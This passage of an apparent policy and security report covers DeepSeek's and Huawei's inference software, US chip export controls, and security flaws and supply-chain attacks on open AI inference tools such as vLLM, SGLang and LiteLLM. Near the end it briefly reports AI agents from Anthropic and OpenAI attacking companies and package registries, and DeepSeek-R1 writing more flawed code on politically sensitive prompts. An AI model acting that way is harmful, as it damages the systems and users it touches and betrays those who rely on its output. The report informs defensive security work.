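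- **Mixing near and far destinations.** Reaching another chip takes 929 nanoseconds through one layer of switches and 2,500 through two. UBEP gives each core a similar mix of both, so that none is left with all the slow transfers.

In a test with eight very popular experts, the slowest core took 62.2 microseconds to send its tokens with CANN EP. Balancing the number of tokens cut this to 48.1, and taking distance into account cut it to 43.5.

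The table gives the time for a small-batch dispatch in microseconds. Liu and colleagues included DeepEP's results on the H800 for reference:

| Dies or GPUs sharing the experts | CANN EP | UBEP | Reduction | DeepEP, H800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 103 | 73 | 29% | 118 |
| 64 | 139 | 101 | 27% | 173 |
| 256 | 151 | 112 | 26% | 194 |

UBEP outperforms DeepEP partly because the H800s' RDMA links carry only about 50 gigabytes a second. The comparison with CANN EP is fairer because both ran on the same machines. UBEP's best result was a 52.4% reduction, in a test with 64 participants and one expert on each.

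Users would notice a smaller difference. With four models running on vLLM's Ascend plugin, UBEP reduced the time per token by at most 11.1%, which makes text generation about 12% faster. Communication took up about half of the time per token, but the hardware was working on it for only about 20%. Much of the rest was waiting and software overhead, so Huawei can still improve its software without better chips.

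The results are for the 910C, and the 950 may behave differently. BIS named the 910C, among other chips, in its guidance, so researchers outside China would have to consider the legal risk before repeating the tests.

### Have the controls failed?

Critics of the controls can point to DeepSeek, which trained a leading model on chips that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market and now serves users on Huawei's chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls "a failure" in May 2025, arguing that they had encouraged Chinese competitors. Huang has an interest in selling to China, but his argument doesn't depend on it. If Chinese labs had been able to buy all the Nvidia chips they wanted, DeepSeek would have had less reason to help Huawei.

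Shan and Patel likewise describe a partnership in which Huawei needs a frontier lab to prove its chips and DeepSeek needs more chips for its models. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's products by 2028 or even 2027, and call Huawei's software ecosystem mature. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) report that DeepSeek already designed V4 partly for inference on Huawei's Ascend chips.

Supporters of the controls reply that efficiency multiplies the chips a lab already has, so a lab with more chips still has an advantage. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with the combined arithmetic speed of 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's output for the year is equivalent to 23 million. We can see how much software could change this by assuming that Nvidia's customers reach 40% utilisation:

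| Utilisation on Ascend | Huawei's output, adjusted for utilisation | Share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 440,000 H100s | 1.9% |
| 40% | 880,000 H100s | 3.8% |
| 100%, which is impossible in practice | 2,200,000 H100s | 9.6% |

Even if DeepSeek and Huawei doubled the utilisation of Ascend chips, Huawei would still have less than a twentieth of Nvidia's output. Doubling utilisation would be a major achievement, though, and would matter a great deal to the labs that use Ascend.

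Better software won't remove the limits on production either. Epoch AI finds that Huawei's main shortage is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which the controls restrict. Chinese-made HBM can support only about 240,000 of the chips Huawei will make this year. Most of the others use slower memory, old stockpiles or smuggled parts, and Epoch AI expects the stockpiles to run out in 2026. Easier programming may increase demand for Ascend chips, but Huawei can't make many more until its suppliers expand production.

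The controls hurt China less in some kinds of work than in others. Decoding usually depends more on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic, and Epoch AI calculates that the Ascend 950DT offers about as much bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300. Epoch assumes a price of $20,000 for the 950DT because Huawei hasn't published one. DeepSeek's Ascend code may therefore do more to help China serve models cheaply than to help it train the largest ones. But the 950DT is the version that needs HBM, so Huawei can make relatively few of them.

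Infrastructure releases also help the United States. If DeepSeek's code for Nvidia chips made Nvidia's entire 2026 output 20% more productive, the gain would equal 4.6 million H100s, about five times Huawei's total production. The real gain is much smaller because many buyers don't need the code or already have something similar. The code for Huawei's Ascend chips, however, mainly benefits China.

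The disagreement is about what would have happened without the controls. Critics of the controls think the chip shortage forced DeepSeek to invent efficient methods and gave Huawei a customer it would not have had otherwise. That is plausible for the software that works around the H800's slow links and for the Ascend release. But Nvidia, Meta and Google have also worked hard on efficiency without such a shortage, so Chinese labs would probably have written some of this software anyway and had more chips to run it on. Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

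The evidence so far is mixed. If the controls were meant to prevent any advanced Chinese AI, they have failed, because Chinese labs have still built strong models. They have also encouraged a competitor to CUDA. But they have kept total computing power in China far lower than it would otherwise be, so they have at least partly succeeded if the goal was to preserve an American lead in computing power.

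### Washington's response to Chinese AI software

American lawmakers have begun to worry about Chinese AI software entering the United States, as well as about American chips leaving. On 20 November 2026, two committees published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The committees compare these models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace. They argue that models are even harder to remove, because companies can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products.

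The investigation looked at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that these companies used Chinese models for tasks such as customer service and coding. The chairmen want to keep such models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American alternatives. In September, Congress had already advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026).

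These efforts focus on models. All five of the House report's main findings concern models or the companies that develop them, not kernels or inference engines. One group of its recommendations is titled "Know What Is Running", and a company making an inventory of what it runs could list DeepSeek's libraries too. But engineers can read a library's source code in a way they can't read a model's weights.

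Some other measures are worded more broadly. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to remove AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent, High-Flyer, from its systems. A matrix library is probably not "AI" in the ordinary sense, but DeepInfer is harder to classify because its only purpose is to run a DeepSeek model. A still broader bill, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025, would have banned imports of AI technology or intellectual property developed in China. The ban would probably have covered DeepEP and 3FS as well as model weights.

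BIS's January 2025 rule on internet-connected cars bans certain Chinese software but exempts open-source software, unless a company has modified it for proprietary use and not shared the changes. A similar exemption for AI would cover most infrastructure releases.

A ban on infrastructure code would be awkward because American companies already depend on it. Nvidia built part of its NCCL EP library from DeepEP's kernels. The House committee quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe a strategy of "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", which means making foreign users dependent on Chinese technology. Permissive licences weaken that dependence because American engineers can keep and modify the code even if DeepSeek stops updating it.

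Restricting what Americans publish would be harder still. BIS could try to narrow the exemption in § 734.7, but a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code. The government can regulate protected speech in some circumstances, but it would have to justify the restriction and explain what it could achieve when Chinese labs are publishing much of the most useful code themselves.

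## Does publishing the code make AI systems more or less secure?

Publishing infrastructure code probably makes it safer for operators who update quickly and keep their clusters off the public internet, because outsiders can find flaws and help fix them. Publishing is riskier for operators who fall behind on updates, since each public fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Attackers can also compromise software without studying its code. In two 2026 attacks on LiteLLM, a popular AI tool, criminals used stolen or leaked credentials to publish malicious versions.

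### Why the software is exposed

An inference engine is a valuable target because it holds the model's weights, reads users' text and often has keys to other systems. Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share models and kernels, explains in *🤗 Kernels* (2026) that a kernel runs with the same privileges as the program that loads it. A malicious kernel can therefore do just as much damage as a compromised engine.

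Much of this software also accepts messages from other machines on its network without checking who sent them. The machines in a cluster constantly exchange data, and checking each message takes extra work and time, so engineers often leave the checks out and assume that outsiders can't reach the machines. Some engines also accept users' requests without checking who sent them. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), a default installation of vLLM has no authentication.

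Copying adds to the risk. Permissive licences let engineers reuse one another's files, and any flaws in those files come with them.

### One flaw in six projects

In November 2025 the security company Oligo Security described a dangerous pattern in six inference projects (The Hacker News, *Researchers find serious AI bugs*, 2025). The projects passed messages between programs with the ZeroMQ library and encoded them in Python's pickle format. Pickled data contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python carries them out when it reads the data. A program that accepts pickled messages from strangers therefore lets those strangers run code on its machine.

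Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ*, named after the pattern, gives these details:

| Project | Severity | Fixed | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | 6.3 or 9.3 out of 10, depending on the scorer | October 2024 | JSON, a format that holds only data, replaced pickle |
| vLLM | Critical | May 2025 | A newer engine without the flaw became the default |
| Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM | 9.3 | May 2025 | A cryptographic check on messages |
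| Modular's Max Server | Not given | June 2025 | Another data format, msgpack, replaced pickle |
| SGLang | Not given | Only partly | Incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve | Not given | Not fixed | None |

The evidence of copying is strongest for SGLang, whose vulnerable file began with the comment "Adapted from vLLM". Modular borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. Oligo doesn't show that vLLM copied Meta's code, so those two teams may have made the same mistake independently. ZeroMQ's Python library offers a convenient function for receiving pickled objects, and Oligo notes that documentation rarely warns about such functions.

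Fixing the flaw in one project did not fix it in the others. vLLM fixed its code seven months after Meta, and Modular a month after that. Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet, though not all were necessarily vulnerable. Some clearly belonged to working inference servers. Oligo demonstrated attacks on two of the products but did not report any by criminals. It sells software that detects this kind of flaw, but four of the projects issued fixes, which supports its findings.

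### New flaws in 2026

Researchers have kept finding serious flaws in the same engines:

| Software | Made public | Severity | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, video input | 2 February 2026 | 9.8 | Version 0.14.1 |
| SGLang, three flaws | 12 March | Not given | Version 0.5.10, by 7 April |
| Transformers, kernel loading | 4 June | 7.8 | Version 5.3.0, released on 4 March |
| vLLM, loading a malicious model | 22 June | Not given | Version 0.22.0 |
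| SGLang, expert-parallel backup | 16 July | 9.1 | None when published |
| SGLang, six flaws | 30 July | Up to 9.8 | None when published |

SGLang's problems show that an unsafe pattern is hard to remove completely. All three of its March flaws involved pickle, according to CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws. Four months later, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) described the same unsafe use of pickle in a feature for expert parallelism. The maintainers had started to replace pickle with msgpack, but a setting that allowed pickle was still on by default. They had not responded to CERT/CC's attempts to coordinate a fix.

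One of the six flaws that CERT/CC published at the end of July could let an outsider copy all of a model's weights by using the Nvidia library that moves data between the cluster's GPUs. This hardly matters to a company that hosts an open-weight model, but it would defeat the main purpose of the security rules at a lab with a private model.

vLLM's February flaw came partly from outside the project, in video-decoding software that vLLM used. Orca Security knew of no confirmed attacks when it wrote about the flaw, although a detailed technical account was already public. CERT/CC's notes on SGLang don't mention any attacks either, but Action1's *CVE-2026-15969* reports a public demonstration for one of the late-July flaws.

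vLLM has also had trouble with repairs. Users can tell it not to run code that comes with a downloaded model, but for some versions two model files overrode that choice, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-27893*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-4944* rates what appears to be the same flaw at 8.8 and describes it as an incomplete fix for two earlier ones.

The flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library for running models, directly involved shared kernels. A malicious model could make the library download and run an attacker's kernel, even if the user had forbidden outside code. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated remote code execution in HuggingFace transformers via config injection* says the flaw affected versions released from August 2025 until the fix in March 2026, on machines that also had Hugging Face's kernels package. Pluto gave users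 time to update by waiting three months after the fix to publish the details, a delay reported in SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026).

### Malicious versions of LiteLLM

LiteLLM lets a program use many companies' models through one interface. It sits above the inference engine, so it isn't low-level software, but developers install it the same way they install vLLM or a kernel package. It handles keys to many AI services, which makes it attractive to thieves.

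In March 2026, attackers obtained LiteLLM's publishing credentials through Trivy, a security scanner that the project used when preparing releases. They published two versions of LiteLLM that stole passwords and keys. The *Incident Report* (2026) from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main site for Python software, counts more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked them. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) instead gives an exposure of about 40 minutes.

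PyPI's figures suggest how many users install new versions automatically. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute:

119,000 ÷ 152 minutes ≈ 780 a minute

780 ÷ 1,700 ≈ 46%

Nearly half of all installations therefore took the newest version without anyone choosing it. Some of these probably came from automated systems that repeatedly install the same package, so the number of victims was much smaller than the number of downloads. The security company CloudSEK later estimated that the attack had reached 2,500 organisations. According to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026), CloudSEK said the figure was a reconstruction of who had been exposed and needed independent checking.

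LiteLLM tightened its release process, but attackers got in again in October. In May, the company had accidentally published a file containing a key, then removed the file without cancelling the key. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the new malicious version was downloaded about 49,000 times in roughly two hours. Four and a half hours after uploading it, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. By late October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

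Neither attack involved DeepSeek's libraries. But DeepSeek's engineers also need credentials to publish code, and someone who stole them could try the same thing.

### Audit against exposure

The main argument for open code is that anyone can inspect it. Oligo could trace a flaw from one engine to another because it could read them all, and any user can repair their own copy without waiting for the maintainers. With a closed engine, customers depend on the company to look for flaws and tell them about any it finds. Open engines may have more published flaws simply because more people can look for them, so the long list for vLLM and SGLang doesn't show that closed engines are safer.

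Critics can point out that public code only becomes more secure if someone fixes its flaws. SGLang's users include large companies, yet some of its serious flaws had no official fix when CERT/CC described them. Attackers can read public code as easily as defenders can, and one flaw may work against many companies that share the code.

AI speeds up both defenders and attackers. BestHub's *LiteLLM Compromised in 46 Minutes* reports that an engineer whose machine crashed during the March attack used Claude Code to work out in two minutes what the malware did. Epoch AI's Firefox test showed that an open-weight model could also help attackers by turning published fixes into working exploits for about $1,000 each.

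The Firefox result matters for any open project because fixes to open code are usually public before most users install them. An operator who installs each fix a week after it is published is protected from an exploit that takes attackers two weeks to build from that fix. If AI reduces that time to one day, the exploit works against the operator for six days. AI can also help maintainers find flaws before a release, but this doesn't protect anyone running an old version.

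AI agents have also attacked the sites that distribute code. G DATA's *Supply chain attack on AI infrastructure* (2026) describes how Anthropic's AI attacked companies on its own and placed a malicious package on PyPI. The package infected 15 systems in less than an hour. Willison (2026) links to a report that in May OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a similar site for Ruby.

### Which defences work against which attacks

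No single defence would have stopped all of these attacks:

| Defence | ShadowMQ flaws | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated network | Keeps outsiders from reaching the flaw | Can stop stolen keys from leaving | Can stop stolen keys from leaving |
| Pinned version | No help | Keeps the old, safe version | Keeps the old, safe version |
| Signature check | No help | Would probably have exposed the fake | No help |
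| Three-day wait before upgrading | No help | PyPI blocks the package first | PyPI removes the package first |

Restricting network access is the best protection against flaws that nobody has fixed yet. CERT/CC advises SGLang's operators not to expose its connections to untrusted networks and to turn off features they don't use. This helps less if an attacker has already broken into another machine in the cluster.

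**Pinning** means choosing an exact version of a package instead of accepting the newest. In March, LiteLLM's official ready-made image was safe because it used pinned versions. Hugging Face's tools can pin kernels with a lock file (*kernels lock*), which records each kernel's revision and a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the kernel.

An operator who pins a version and never changes it also keeps its flaws. Waiting a few days before each upgrade delays security fixes too, so PyPI recommends combining the delay with a scanner that identifies those fixes, which operators can then install at once. Willison thinks waiting is probably the best defence against malicious packages for now, but it relies on someone else spotting the attack first.

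**Signatures** show who published a file. The developer signs it with a private key, and users check the signature with a public one. In March, attackers bypassed LiteLLM's release system and uploaded their packages directly, so checking for the project's usual signature would probably have caught them. In October, the attackers controlled the release system itself. LiteLLM said the system "built, signed and published" the malicious version, so its signature was genuine.

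Hugging Face's kernel tools use signing keys that expire quickly, so an old key is of little use to a thief. The tools can also check that a signature came from an approved build process, but as of July 2026 they did not check signatures when loading a kernel, so users had to run the check themselves. Hugging Face's *kernels verify-signature* gives an example in which the check fails because a version of the FlashAttention 2 kernel has no signature. By default, the tools load kernels only from publishers that Hugging Face trusts.

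A signature also can't show that a compiled kernel matches its public source. To check that, outsiders need a reproducible build, which produces exactly the same file every time. They can then compile the source themselves and compare the results. Hugging Face's *Secure your kernels* says the company is still working towards full reproducibility. It also tells developers never to accept ready-made binaries from contributors, because harmless-looking source code may come with a malicious compiled file.

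Compiling on the user's machine avoids part of this problem but creates another. OpenAI's Triton language saves compiled kernels and reuses them without checking whether they have changed. Red Hat's *Protecting Triton kernel deployments with cryptographic signatures* (2026) says it is unclear whether attackers could exploit this, but a corrupted file could cause crashes or wrong results.

### Using identical outputs to detect tampering

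DeepSeek designed its kernels to produce identical outputs for the same input to help with debugging and training, but this could also help an operator notice tampering. The operator can rerun some requests on a trusted machine with the same hardware, software and settings, and any difference in the outputs means something has changed. Without identical outputs, the effects of a small malicious change could be mistaken for ordinary rounding differences.

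The check can miss malicious code that acts only on rare requests. If the code affects a fraction f of requests and the operator reruns n of them at random, the chance of catching it is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the operator reruns 10,000 requests, it has a 63% chance of catching code that affects one request in 10,000, but only a 1% chance of catching code that affects one in a million. The check also can't detect malware that copies keys without changing any answers, as the LiteLLM malware did, and it fails if the trusted machine runs the same malicious code. In DeepInfer, the features that keep outputs identical work only on Nvidia chips, so operators using Ascend chips can't rely on them.

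### DeepEP's risky instruction

Some risks come from a developer's own shortcuts. Version 1 of DeepEP gave up a guarantee of correctness for speed. Its kernels have to read memory that other processors are changing, and they use an instruction meant for data that stays the same. Nvidia documents the instruction but doesn't define the result of using it on changing data. The instruction may read from a cache that the chip doesn't keep up to date, so a kernel could receive old data.

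DeepSeek found that a similar instruction gave wrong results. It then added an option to keep the data out of the chip's nearest cache and got correct results in tests on Hopper GPUs. In the *DeepEP* documentation, DeepSeek acknowledges that its explanation for why this works is a guess.

DeepSeek handled the risk fairly well. It explained the problem publicly, provided a setting that turns the instruction off, and listed its removal as future work. But the instruction was on by default, and DeepSeek told users to turn it off if the kernels didn't work on their hardware. Old data could make the model's answers slightly worse without making a kernel fail visibly, so an operator with untested hardware would do better to turn the instruction off first and compare the results.

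There is no sign that an attacker could exploit this instruction, so it is more a reliability concern than a security one. A closed library could contain the same shortcut without its users knowing.

### Deliberate backdoors in Chinese code

There seems to be no public evidence that DeepSeek or any other Chinese lab has put a deliberate backdoor in its infrastructure code. The engine flaws described here look like ordinary mistakes, and most were in projects that began in the United States. But few people can review low-level GPU code, and DeepInfer has been public for less than seven weeks, so the lack of reported backdoors is only modest evidence that there are none.

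Open-source code can hide a backdoor. In 2024, a contributor who had spent more than two years gaining the maintainers' trust added one to XZ Utils, a compression tool used in many Linux systems. Part of the malicious code was in the release files but not in the public repository. A Microsoft engineer discovered the backdoor after noticing that logins took about half a second too long.

DeepGEMM is harder to compromise in that way, because it compiles its kernels on the user's machine from source code that anyone can read. A matrix kernel also has no reason to contact the internet, so an operator can block its access. DeepEP and DeepInfer deserve closer review, since they need network access and handle users' data. But reviewers may not be able to tell a backdoor from a mistake, because anyone who wanted to plant one could have used the pickle pattern that several American teams wrote by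 accident. In either case, the sensible response is to fix the flaw and limit what the software can reach.

CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a prompt mentioned topics that the Chinese government considers sensitive. CrowdStrike did not conclude that DeepSeek had intended this. Engineers can't find such behaviour by reading the model's weights, and it persists whichever engine runs the model. A company that runs DeepSeek-R1 on vLLM therefore still has to test for it, while one that uses DeepGEMM to run an American model does not. American restrictions on Chinese AI don't always distinguish between models and infrastructure code. Another concern, that DeepSeek's own app sends users' text to servers in China, doesn't apply to a company that runs the published code on its own machines.
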